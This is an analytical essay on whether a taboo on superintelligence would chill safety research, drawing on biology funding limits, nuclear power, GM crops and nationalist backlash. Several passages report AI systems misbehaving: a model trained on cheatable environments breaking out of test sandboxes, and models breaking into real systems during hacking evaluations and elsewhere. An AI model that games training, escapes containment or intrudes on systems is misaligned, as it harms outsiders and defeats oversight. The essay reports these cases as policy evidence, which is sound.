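President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), reached much further. It covers research on any infectious agent or toxin if the work could have "significant societal consequences" and seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes. These include resistance to drugs, weaker protection from vaccines, and the ability to infect new hosts. The order called for suspending federally funded work of this kind until a new policy was ready, and set a 120-day deadline for that policy. According to Elliott (2025), the NIH told institutions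 on 18 June to review all their projects by the end of that month.

The policy came out on 28 July 2026, nearly eleven months late. A Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), says 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The order counts making a microbe drug-resistant as dangerous, and researchers often study resistance in tuberculosis, which may explain why so many of these projects are on the list.

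Under the policy, the government will not fund dangerous gain-of-function research. An independent body will review borderline projects, and institutions must check all their life science research, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Under the order, officials may treat one researcher's violation as the institution's own and bar the institution from federal life science grants for up to five years, which gives a university good reason to stop a project that is probably legal.

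Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned against risky research, welcomes the policy. He notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that the policy mostly leaves purely computational work alone. Lipsitch thinks it could turn out to be too lax or too strict. According to 虎嗅网, Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

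The 40 suspensions suggest that a broad definition can stop research that few people would have called dangerous. They are not evidence of such a chill, because the government ordered them. To find a chill, someone would have to count the permitted projects that scientists never proposed.

### The limit on stem cell lines

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, and in the 1990s scientists obtained human ones by destroying embryos. In 1995 Congress passed the Dickey–Wicker amendment, which forbids federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Private funding was still allowed, and James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin used money from Geron, a biotechnology company, to isolate the first human embryonic stem cells in 1998. A government lawyer then concluded that the cells were not embryos, so federal grants could support research on cells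 that others had extracted without federal money.

In August 2001 President Bush limited federal grants for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. (A cell line is a population of cells that a laboratory keeps growing from a single source.) States, companies and donors could still fund research on new lines. In one sense the policy was a relaxation, since the federal government had never before paid for such research. But most of the old lines had been grown with mouse cells and were of little use for treating patients, and a laboratory with federal grants had to keep its work on new lines physically separate from its federally funded work.

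Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured how the funding limit affected American research on human embryonic stem cells. They took 16 important articles in the field from an NIH report of June 2001 and counted the later papers that cited them, classing each as American or foreign by the corresponding author's address. A falling American share would prove little by itself, because science was spreading to other countries anyway, so they compared the field with RNA interference, a way of silencing genes, using 51 key articles. Research on RNA interference faced no funding limit. American scientists had made the breakthroughs in both fields in 1998, other countries took up both at a similar rate before 2001, and researchers could not easily switch between them.

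In simplified form, the comparison is:

effect = (S after ÷ S before) ÷ (R after ÷ R before)

S is the ratio of American to foreign papers that build on the stem cell articles, and R is the same ratio for RNA interference. Suppose S falls from 1 to 0.6 while R falls from 1 to 0.9. The effect is 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or 0.67, so American stem cell output, relative to foreign output, is about a third lower than if it had followed the trend in RNA interference. The full model also adjusts for the year, the age of each article and how often scientists cite it.

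American output was about 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below in 2002–03, and 29% below in 2004–07. Furman and colleagues found that the gap was no longer significant by 2007.

Over the whole period, output fell by about 33% at the 25 leading American universities and 46% at other American institutions. The leading universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while the others never quite caught up. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Scientists also found partners abroad. Papers with both American and foreign authors dropped in 2001 but were unaffected after that, unlike papers with only American authors.

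*Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an article in The Scientist, argues that the policy increased funding by prompting states, companies and donors to step in. That may be true of the later years, but private donors and foreign partners better explain how the recovery began. It was already under way in December 2005, when New Jersey became the first state to award research grants.

The funding limit itself does not easily explain the 2001 figure. Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so most papers published that year came from work that began before Bush's August announcement. Nor had anyone lost a federal grant for this research, because there had been none. They point instead to the uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put grant applications on hold. If they are right, scientists held back because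 they expected a restriction. Furman and colleagues accept that some other change in 2001 could have contributed.

The study also offers slight evidence that the restrictions may have discouraged neighbouring work. When Furman and colleagues used research on adult and animal stem cells for comparison, the American shortfall was significant only in 2002–03. The American share of that comparison research also declined, beginning in 2003. If scientists had simply moved into those permitted fields, American output there should have risen and the gap should have looked larger. This evidence is only suggestive, because many laboratories used several kinds of cell, and Furman and colleagues favour the explanation that researchers could switch too easily for the comparison to work.

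Fred Gage of the Salk Institute is a clearer case. He could legally continue his privately funded work on human embryonic cells, but he told The Scientist, in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, that he was limiting it because raising money and equipping a separate laboratory took too much away from his other research.

It is harder to tell how much work moved abroad. The main figures compare American output with foreign output, so a gap could mean that American laboratories did less or that foreign ones did more. The joint papers suggest that some work the American government would not fund continued in other countries, with Americans still taking part.

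### Dropping permitted work after a controversy

A chilling effect is easiest to see when the research isn't banned. In July 2003 Representative Patrick Toomey tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for studies of sexual behaviour. The House rejected his amendment by two votes. That October a congressional aide mistakenly sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants, mostly on sexual behaviour and drug use. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed and defended every grant on it, and no researcher lost a grant.

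Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, asked the targeted scientists what they had done since. She interviewed 30 of them in 2005–06 and then sent a survey to all 162, of whom 82 replied (51%). Of these:

- 51% had removed "red flag" words, such as "gay" and "needle-exchange", from later grant applications;
- 17% had dropped studies or decided not to renew them;
- 7% had redesigned studies to make them less sensitive, for example by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people from sexual minorities;
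- 71% agreed that the controversy had created a chilling effect;
- four people had changed careers or moved because of it, one of them to another country.

About one in ten said they were proud to be on the list. Even scientists who said the attack had strengthened their commitment censored themselves.

The survey relies on what scientists remembered about their own motives two or three years later, and it has no comparison group. Those who had felt the controversy most may also have been the most likely to reply. But even if nobody who ignored the survey had dropped a study, the 14 respondents who did (17% of 82) would still make up about 9% of all those targeted, which is a substantial effect for a controversy that took away no money.

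Research continues when scientists disguise it instead of abandoning it. Some of the scientists thought the new wording was harmless, while others complained that it made important grants harder to find. Disguise could do more damage in AI. If a university called its study of deceptive models a study of "communication errors", inspectors looking for forbidden projects would have more trouble distinguishing that study from a project that really was hiding something.

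### Which AI safety research needs the strongest models

A ban on superintelligence would leave today's models legal, so most safety research on them would still be allowed. The danger is that the ban would discourage this research anyway. Research on systems close to superintelligence would be forbidden or would soon run out of new models to study. How much this limit matters depends on the kind of research.

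| Research | Does it need the most capable models? |
|---|---|
| Tests of what a new model can do before release | Yes, because an older model cannot show what the new one has learned |
| Methods for reading a model's internal workings | Not at first, but researchers must repeat the work on stronger models to know whether it still holds |
| Studies of how faulty training produces bad behaviour | Often not, since researchers can train a flawed model on purpose |
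| Secure test environments | Not to build one, but a strong model is the best way to find its weaknesses |
| Equipment for checking what chips compute | No |

In a 2026 study of faulty training, Anthropic trained a model in 80 environments that allowed cheating, then placed it in simulated computer systems. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other simulated systems, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic's ordinary models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. A researcher could do much of this work with an existing model, though a law against training certain skills, such as cyberattack, might make it legally risky.

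Results from weaker models may not apply to stronger ones, however. Anthropic reports that preventing models from cheating in training becomes harder as they become more capable. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely. If scientists could reach that agreement only by studying increasingly strong systems, a strict ban might prevent them from reaching it.

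Supporters of a ban can reply that protection from superintelligence is unnecessary if nobody builds it. Virologists say they must study dangerous mutations because these may arise naturally, whereas a superintelligence will not. This reply is strong if the ban holds, but if a secret or foreign project continues, its builders may have to rely on safety research that stopped years earlier.

The stem cell study also suggests that a chilling effect would hurt independent researchers with small grants most, because they resemble the American institutions that never quite caught up. AI companies do not depend on public money, so safety research could be left increasingly to the companies whose products it examines. A criminal ban could affect the companies too, although the scientists Kempner studied censored themselves without any legal threat.

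### When Anthropic stopped its own tests

To test whether a new model can hack, developers give it simulated targets and switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. Anthropic has called these evaluations a "critical step". On 30 July 2026 it reported that its models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents, because an outside tester's environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. A few days later the UK AI Security Institute reported another case from its own tests.

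Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its internal ones. It also paused some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). By 31 August both sets of evaluations were running again under stricter rules. Outside testers must now state the limits in every prompt, monitor each run as it happens, and use sealed environments, normally without internet access.

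The halt suspended safety testing. Anthropic says that tests by American and British government bodies have "materially improved" the security of its systems, so a longer halt could have left weaknesses undiscovered. A halt in testing does the least harm if developers delay releasing new models until testing resumes.

Anthropic stopped the tests after they had harmed outsiders, much as accidents led officials in 2014 to pause virus experiments that some scientists considered protective. The interruption is therefore not evidence that stigma chills safety research. It was also useful, because the company used it to make the tests safer.

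### Exempting safety work

The obvious way to protect safety research is to exempt it from the norm. The 2014 pause shows that exemptions can work, since nearly half of the paused projects got one. The MERS researchers had a particularly good case because they could explain why the ability they were giving the virus was unlikely to make it more dangerous to people. Someone testing an AI model for hacking skills cannot make this argument, because the test must bring out the dangerous skills themselves.

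Safety and capability research also overlap. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat, and returned those to use only after repairing them. This was safety work, but it probably also made training more effective. A hacking test likewise measures both how dangerous a model is and how much it has improved.

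A generous exemption would invite abuse like that seen in scientific whaling. A narrow one would leave researchers with the uncertainty that Fouchier complained of and give universities a reason to refuse doubtful projects. A rule like the one that replaced the virus pause in 2017 would require many studies to use smaller or older models. Testing what the newest model can do would require a separate exemption, with containment rules like those Anthropic adopted in August.

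## Stigma that spread too far: nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Some of the scientists Kempner surveyed dropped studies they knew were legal. Voters and consumers usually know much less about a technology than the people who work on it, so they may reject technologies that only resemble the ones they fear. A taboo on superintelligence could therefore deprive the public of useful kinds of AI. Economists have tried to estimate the cost of similar losses for nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

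### How stigma travels

*Coping with Stigma* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1999) compares a frightening event to a stone dropped in a pond. The ripples reach the victims, then the company responsible, and sometimes the whole industry. A longer 1997 draft of the paper explains why some events have wider effects than others. A train crash that kills many people changes little because everyone understands trains, but people take a small accident in an unfamiliar system as a warning of worse to come. For example, a San Francisco newspaper once reported a minor valve failure at a reactor in England.

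Stigma spreads from one thing to another when people associate both with the same images. In research on a planned nuclear waste store in Nevada, Slovic and others asked people what came to mind when they thought of various cities, and had them rate each image as good or bad. In one study, the ratings predicted where people took holidays over the next 18 months. People associated the waste store with "death" and "pollution". Those who already associated Nevada with nuclear weapons tests were much less keen to go there on holiday.

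A shared name can also spread stigma. Hospitals dropped the word "nuclear" from nuclear magnetic resonance imaging, partly because it alarmed patients, although the scanners use no radioactive material. In *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization* (2019), Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues tried to separate dread of nuclear power from other objections in an experiment with 1,226 Americans. Participants supported more nuclear power when they compared the risks of energy sources without knowing which was which, according to Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power*.

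Stigma also spreads when people can't tell the dangerous version of a product from the safe one. In 1989 an American television programme said that Alar, a chemical used on apples, could cause cancer. Shoppers could not see which apples had been treated, so millions stopped buying any. Growers claimed losses of more than $100 million.

Kunreuther and Slovic don't think stigma is always harmful. A restaurant with poor hygiene deserves its bad name, and its lost business may make other restaurants more careful. It can be hard to tell at the time whether a reaction is excessive. In 1999 they could not say whether Europeans were right to shun British beef over "mad cow" disease. The human form of the disease has killed 178 people in Britain, so the caution looks more reasonable now.

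### Closing reactors in Germany and Japan

Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors within months of the Fukushima accident of March 2011, and two more by 2017. About 250,000 people had joined protests after the accident. The economics of running the reactors had not changed, so researchers can treat the closures as the result of politics and estimate their effects.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the effects of the nuclear closures using hourly data from 2010 to 2017. They trained a machine learning model to predict each power plant's output from demand, weather, fuel prices and other conditions, then compared the predictions with and without the closures. On average, the closures removed 53.2 billion kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 billion of that, net imports 10.2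 billion and gas 8.3 billion. Carbon dioxide emissions rose by 36 million tonnes a year, or 13%.

Jarvis and colleagues estimate that the extra air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. They value each life at $7.9 million, so the deaths account for $8.7 billion of a total cost of about $12 billion a year, or over 70%. They also estimated the cost of the deaths from pollution monitors near the plants and got $4.3 billion, but that method counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant, about 7.5% of the population. The later journal version, Jarvis (2022), *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*, puts the total at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

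Whether this was too much depends on the accidents the closures prevented. Suppose a major accident would cost €300 billion, well above the Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima. Closing the ten reactors would then be worth €3 billion a year if together they had a 1% chance of such an accident each year. By 2017 the world's reactors had run for about 17,000 reactor-years, with two major accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors have about a 0.1% chance of a major accident each year. The closures therefore look like a mistake even at the bottom of the range, unless German reactors were several times more dangerous than the world average or an accident would have cost far more than €300 billion.

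The estimate also depends on what Germany would have done without the phase-out. After deciding on it, the government raised its target for renewable electricity in 2020 from 30% to 35%. If the phase-out caused some of the growth in wind and solar power, a Germany that had kept its reactors would have burned more coal than a simple comparison assumes. Jarvis and colleagues tested this by removing 30 billion kilowatt-hours of renewable electricity from the scenario without closures. Their study ends in 2017, so it can't measure the longer-term benefits that defenders of the policy expect. Gawel and Strunz (2014) argue in *Germany’s decision to phase out nuclear power is fundamentally sensible* that replacing both nuclear power and fossil fuels with renewables makes economic sense in the long run.

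Germans were still arguing about the nuclear phase-out in April 2026, when a former finance minister claimed that it had not harmed the country. Brussels Signal's *Former German finance minister claims nuclear phase out has not harmed the country* (2026) contrasted this claim with an estimate of 19,200 early deaths from pollution over a decade, made by the Anthropocene Institute, which favours nuclear power. That rate is well above the one Jarvis and colleagues found for the earlier closures.

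In Japan, the harm came from higher electricity bills. All the country's reactors stopped after Fukushima, and power companies bought expensive fossil fuels instead. Prices rose most in regions that had relied most on nuclear power, and Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used this difference to study the harm.

They found that people facing higher electricity prices used less electricity, and that more of them died in very cold weather. In 21 large cities with 28% of the population, they estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014. Their summary, the Cato Institute's *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, compares this with an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. Those add up to 1,362, slightly more than the cities' total, so the claim that the shutdown killed more people than the accident within four years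 depends on extending the result to the whole country.

A government deciding whether to close reactors should weigh the deaths from higher electricity prices against the risk of another accident, rather than against the deaths in the evacuation. Closing reactors in 2012 could not save anyone who had already died.

### Fear or construction costs

Public fear may be a smaller obstacle to new reactors than cost. When Abdulla and colleagues published their experiment, Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) described the huge expense of new reactors, rather than public fear, as the industry's biggest problem. Two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia support this view. They had strong political backing in the state but started up about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate.

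Fear can raise costs, however, if it leads to stricter rules and longer delays. A 2020 study of American reactors by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that both safety requirements and poor productivity on building sites contributed to rising costs. Construction costs can't explain why Germany closed reactors it had already paid for. The evidence for harmful stigma is therefore much stronger for closures than for the long decline in new building.

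### Crops and Golden Rice

Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies of modified soybeans, maize and cotton in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2014). On average, the modified crops raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68%, and cut chemical pesticide use by 37%. The gains were larger in developing countries, and larger for insect-resistant crops than for those that tolerate weedkiller.

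Farmers who adopt a new crop may be more skilled than their neighbours, which would exaggerate the crop's benefits in some of these studies. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no sign in national data that modified crops had made American yields grow faster. Both findings may be right, because American farmers already had other ways to control pests. European farmers are in a similar position, so the studies' averages probably overstate what they lose by not growing modified crops.

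Opposition to Golden Rice is harder to defend. Its inventors added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills young children. Greenpeace opposed the rice partly because it expected it to open the way for other modified crops. Stigma can therefore spread through deliberate strategy as well as confusion, when campaigners resist a useful product to protect a wider prohibition.

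In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because of the delay in approving Golden Rice. They calculated that a rational government would have kept delaying only if it valued the drawbacks of approval at $199 million a year or more. That figure is the weight the objections must have carried in the government's decision, not a measurement of damage.

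The calculation assumes that Golden Rice was ready soon after 2000. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and his colleague Dominic Glover dispute this, pointing to the trouble breeders had producing varieties that yielded well. The first version also contained little beta-carotene, and a much richer one appeared only in 2005. Activists can't be responsible for the years when farmers had no suitable variety to plant.

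The Philippines approved commercial growing of golden rice in 2021, but in April 2024 its Court of Appeals revoked the permit, citing the lack of scientific consensus on safety. Regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already judged the rice safe to eat. Campaigners who want to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe would need to specify who decides when scientists have reached agreement.

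The European Union has struggled to decide which plants to regulate as genetically modified. Breeders have long used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations, and the EU exempts the resulting plants from most of its rules on modified organisms. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants altered by newer, more precise methods were not exempt. More than seven years later, in December 2025, negotiators provisionally agreed to release many gene-edited plants from those rules if conventional breeding could have produced similar changes. Plants edited to tolerate weedkiller would not qualify.

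Stigma does not spread to every product of the same technology. Diabetics have used insulin from genetically modified bacteria since the 1980s with little protest, probably because they benefit directly and the alternatives are worse. Ordinary AI may likewise be protected from a taboo on superintelligence because many people already use it at work or for advice.

### The exchange in Persuasion

In a June 2026 essay in Persuasion, Miotti calls for a ban on superintelligence alone, meaning fully autonomous systems that could overpower a country's security institutions. A reply in the magazine objected that such a ban would block useful tools. Miotti's definition doesn't cover translation programs or systems that read X-rays, so the objection is stronger against how governments would enforce the ban than against its wording.

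Miotti wants to monitor chips and data centres, which ordinary AI also uses. He warns that within a few years, better algorithms and hardware could make it possible to build superintelligence with too few resources to monitor. A limit on computing power would therefore have to tighten. If the computing needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to drop to about 4 × 10^23 after five years to give the same protection. OpenAI used roughly that much to train GPT-3 in 2020. At that level, a limit meant for superintelligence could also apply to a hospital's or a university's model.

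Miotti's argument could also spread stigma beyond superintelligence, even though his definition does not. He says engineers grow AI systems from data and don't know how they work inside, which is as true of a customer service chatbot as of the most advanced model. A reader frightened by this has no obvious reason to fear only superintelligence. Companies also blur the distinction between superintelligence and other AI. Miotti quotes OpenAI's description of itself as "a superintelligence research company", and Meta uses the word for a personal assistant. In *Talking About Recycled Water—And Stigmatizing It*, Slovic (2009) warned the water industry that its own language could put people off its product.

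Governments can restrict useful AI without a taboo. According to Miotti, the Trump administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos model and Fable 5, its scaled-back public version, and Anthropic had to disable both. The administration acted on national security grounds, not out of a belief that nobody should build such systems.

### Why people oppose data centres

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, reported that local opposition blocked or delayed American data centre projects worth $64 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. The residents it described complained mainly about electricity bills, water, noise, land and tax breaks, so their opposition is weak evidence that fear of superintelligence is already spreading.

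Amsterdam and Singapore both paused new data centres in 2019 over land and electricity, three years before ChatGPT made advanced AI a common public worry. This suggests that residents who complain about problems such as noise are not using them as a stand-in for fears about the fate of humanity, which a planning board can't act on.

Some national opposition to data centres is about AI itself. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres, saying that democracy needed time to catch up and that the benefits should not go only to the richest 1%. Those worries are about the concentration of power and wealth, which a safe and obedient AI could make worse. So far there is little sign that a taboo on superintelligence is turning people against data centres, though campaigners against both could join forces and make the two causes harder to separate.

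Researchers could test this by telling different groups of residents that the same proposed building would be used to store files, run office software or train advanced AI. If opposition were higher only in the group told about AI, concerns about electricity and land could not explain the difference.

### What looks safe below the line

A narrow taboo can cause the opposite error. Tannenwald noted in 1999 that the nuclear taboo makes other weapons seem acceptable because they are "conventional", however destructive they are. Germany's nuclear phase-out had a similar effect on energy. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that the public may notice deaths from coal smoke less than the risk of a nuclear accident.

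AI systems that nobody calls superintelligent can already do serious damage. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Miotti quotes the head of the National Security Agency as saying that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. If people came to treat superintelligence as the only dangerous kind of AI, a company could present such a model as safe because it isn't superintelligent.

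The British draft bill is meant to avoid this by covering precursors such as skill at cyberattack, but that exposes more ordinary research to criminal prosecution. Separate rules on testing and security would suit these systems better, but legislators who had just banned superintelligence might feel less pressure to pass them.

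## Defiance: when condemnation makes a project more attractive

Stigma usually makes people avoid a project, but it can also draw people to it if they resent the condemnation. If enough engineers, officials or voters reacted that way, a campaign to make superintelligence unthinkable could win superintelligence new supporters. This might happen in at least three ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

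### Three kinds of defiance

The psychologist Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance holds that people who lose a freedom they thought they had feel an urge to get it back, and start to find the forbidden option more attractive. In an early experiment, experimenters told students that one of the records they had rated was no longer available. Students who had expected to choose freely which record to keep then tended to rate that one more highly. A few years later, the county around Miami banned detergents containing phosphates. Michael Mazis and his colleagues found that women in Miami rated these detergents more highly than women in Tampa did, where shops still sold them.

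An engineer at a leading AI company might experience a ban on superintelligence as this kind of loss. Most voters never expected to build superintelligence, so they should feel little reactance unless the ban also affected AI tools they already use.

Defensive nationalism works through group loyalty. People draw some of their self-esteem from their country, so they may take foreign criticism of its policies personally. They look for counterarguments and can end up more satisfied with the policy. This reaction should depend on who is criticizing and should be strongest among the people proudest of their country.

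In counter-stigma, a group takes pride in the label others use to condemn it. The political scientist Rebecca Adler-Nissen described this as one of three responses in a 2014 article on how states manage stigma. West Germany accepted the world's judgment after 1945 and worked to become a normal country again. Austria denied deserving any stigma in 2000, when other European governments cut back relations because a far-right party had joined its government. Cuba responded with counter-stigma, turning American hostility into a source of pride. This response requires a group whose members value each other's approval more than their critics'.

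A ban passed by someone's own city council can cause reactance but not defensive nationalism. People can feel reactance in private, but defiance only works as a badge if other people see it.

### American criticism and the Chinese public

Some of the clearest evidence of defensive nationalism comes from China. *Citizens and Condemnation* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2018) surveyed 1,200 Chinese internet users in February 2016. One group read that an American spokeswoman had said the Chinese government must improve women's rights. Another read the same words from an African Union spokeswoman, and a control group read nothing. The American criticism reduced complaints about women's rights by about 6.6 percentage points and willingness to sign a petition for improvements by about 7.7. The African Union's criticism had no effect.

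The backlash was stronger among people with more national pride. In separate interviews with 100 Chinese citizens, many said the United States made such comments only to attack China. At the end of the survey, respondents read that the spokeswoman blamed the government rather than the Chinese people. When they answered again, the backlash had disappeared. Critics may therefore provoke less anger if they blame a country's leaders rather than its people, though respondents may just have calmed down by the second time.

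*Meeting the Dalai Lama and Perceptions of Democracy in China* examines President Obama's 2011 meeting with the Dalai Lama. Belief that China was democratic rose after the meeting. Among people of above-average patriotism, it was more than 11 points higher in the next five days.

In the women's rights experiment, people could not avoid the criticism. In *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) asked 1,163 Chinese internet users in June 2021 which of three articles they wanted to read. About a third chose one headlined "The U.S. condemns China's COVID-19 response", and they were less nationalist than the rest. He then randomly gave respondents either that article or one about monster movies.

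The criticism raised satisfaction with the central government by 3 points and with local government by 4.8 among people who had not wanted to read it. It had almost no effect on people who had wanted to. Even among those who rallied to the government, opinions of its COVID-19 policies hardly changed, and support for independent inquiries into its early response rose by 5 to 6 points. Condemnation can therefore help a government without making the condemned policy more popular.

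Gruffydd-Jones concludes that a large backlash requires wide publicity, which the Chinese government can supply. He found that the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported at least 228 instances of foreign human rights pressure between 1979 and 2011. The pressure came mainly from the United States, and the paper rarely reported criticism from neutral, non-Western sources. ChinaFile's *China’s Vulnerability to International Pressure on Human Rights Practices* argues that Beijing puts enormous effort into suppressing foreign condemnation because it damages the government's image. Both accounts can be right if officials publicize the criticism that helps them and censor the rest. If officials wanted public support for a superintelligence project, they could publicize American demands that China stop.

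### Friends, rivals and insiders

*Whose critique matters?* (Abramson, Menon and Gitlin, 2024) reports that in Israel, criticism from foreigners and from the diaspora caused a backlash on the issue in question, while criticism from Israelis did not. A shared identity was apparently not enough to prevent a backlash when the critics lived abroad.

According to the University of Chicago, the political scientist Rochelle Terman's 2023 book *The Geopolitics of Shaming* argues that shaming is most common where it is least likely to work, and that it often makes abuses worse. Criticizing a rival does little harm to a relationship that is already bad, but the rival has little reason to listen. In a 2018 study of United Nations human rights reviews, Terman and Erik Voeten found that governments went easier on their strategic partners but were more likely to accept recommendations from them.

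CISAC's *State shaming often ineffective* adds that shaming fails if the target does not accept the norm. Its example is Western criticism of Uganda and Nigeria over gay rights, which can look like meddling to a government that sees nothing wrong with its laws. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has accepted that building superintelligence would be wrong, so each would probably dismiss the other's condemnation as meddling.

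Foreign criticism can also work as intended. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz studied how national samples of Americans responded to shaming over the Paris climate agreement, which relies on social pressure for enforcement. Shaming by foreign countries increased support for complying, and criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries. Shaming worked best when the United States had partly complied, although in that case the government could weaken the effect by answering its critics. Democrats were more receptive than other respondents.

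These results don't easily fit a simple rule that criticism provokes people when it comes from rivals and persuades them when it comes from friends. One possible explanation is that the Paris experiments concerned an international agreement, and people may find it harder to dismiss a foreigner who points to a broken promise. If so, condemning a superintelligence project would be less likely to backfire after a treaty than before one. Research on foreign climate criticism, reported by New Security Beat, found that strong nationalists were more defensive and less willing to express regret, so some people may resist with or without a treaty.

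Outside experiments, it is hard to show that criticism caused the support that followed it. A few weeks after the International Court of Justice ruled against Japan's Antarctic whaling in 2014, an Asahi Shimbun poll found that 60% of Japanese people supported research whaling, although only 14% said they ate whale meat. National pride probably explains part of that gap, but the poll cannot show that the ruling increased support.

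Snyder (2019) cites the Trump administration's separation of asylum-seeking parents from their children as a case in which intense public shaming had little effect. But Trump ordered an end to the policy in June 2018, at the height of the protests. Many of the critics were Americans, including some in his own party, which fits the Israeli finding about domestic critics.

### Accelerationists and companies named after superintelligence

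The best candidate for counter-stigma in AI is effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", a movement that appeared on Twitter in 2022 and wants AI to develop as fast as possible. Its name parodies effective altruism, a movement that had funded much of the early work on AI safety. In December 2023, Forbes identified e/acc's best-known founder, who called himself Beff Jezos, as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Supporters put "e/acc" beside their usernames and call their opponents "doomers" and "decels" (short for decelerationists). The critic Benjamin Noys popularised the word "accelerationism" itself as a term of criticism before others adopted it.

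However, the movement began before ChatGPT and about three years before the Statement on Superintelligence. Its founders had their own reasons for wanting rapid progress, including economic growth and a belief that civilisation should use ever more energy. Warnings from effective altruists clearly influenced its name and its jokes. The movement became widely known in 2023, when AI systems and warnings about them were both attracting attention, so we cannot tell from its growth whether the systems or the warnings drew people in.

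Several AI developers have put "superintelligence" in the name of a company or team. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped start Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, and Meta created its Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025, both before the Statement. Microsoft announced its MAI Superintelligence Team a few weeks after it. "Safe" and Microsoft's "humanist" are concessions to critics, and a company that wanted to defy those critics would have little use for a reassuring label. The names more likely appeal to investors and engineers who already want superintelligence, and they suggest that the word carries little stigma among them.

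### Trump's "conspiracy"

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his essay on pacing AI, Trump told a reporter that negative forces were bringing up dangers that would never happen. The next day he called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" and said only China was happy about it, according to Common Dreams.

The Chinese newspaper presents foreign critics as enemies of the nation, and Trump presented American critics as helping an enemy. Such accusations might create a nationalist backlash that would not otherwise occur. Israelis did not react against domestic critics, perhaps because they saw them as part of their own group. But if Trump's supporters come to believe that critics of AI serve China, being American may no longer protect those critics from a backlash. Steve Bannon's signature on the Statement gives campaigners some defence, since he would be hard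 to portray as a friend of Beijing.

Trump's enthusiasm for AI predates the criticism he was answering. His administration published an AI Action Plan with more than 90 measures in July 2025, three months before the Statement. David Sacks, who coordinated the plan, said the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power. Two weeks after the "conspiracy" remark, Trump signed the voluntary White House accord, a small step toward his critics that one would not expect if condemnation had made him more determined.

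Defiant language can win a leader support even without a change in policy. Princeton University Press's *When does shaming backfire?* describes a right-wing "politics of non-apology" and warns that abusive leaders can exploit a nationalist backlash against shaming.

### Miller's case for a moral backlash

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller expects moral condemnation to slow AI. In an essay of May 2023, he argued that forecasts of AI progress concentrate on technical difficulty and assume that developers will keep getting the resources they need. He predicted that job losses, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence could provoke a worldwide backlash, which would restrict four of those resources:

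- Talent: researchers would move to fields such as cybersecurity or gaming rather than lose friends, partners and status.
- Money: investors would avoid AI as many already avoid tobacco and weapons, and a large company might sell its AI laboratory to protect its share price.
- Supplies: chip sellers, cloud providers, banks and law firms would refuse to deal with AI companies for fear of being condemned too.
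- Legal permission: legislators would find AI easier to ban once the public thought it was evil, as happened with human cloning.

Miller thinks global regulation is probably impossible without global stigma. He also believes AI researchers are especially vulnerable to stigma because they are used to being admired. By contrast, people who study intelligence or behaviour genetics have faced moral attacks for decades, and those who remain tend to be disagreeable, brave and good at coping. This suggests a limit to his argument. A first wave of condemnation might drive many AI researchers away, but those who stayed would be harder to shame and might develop a counter-stigma.

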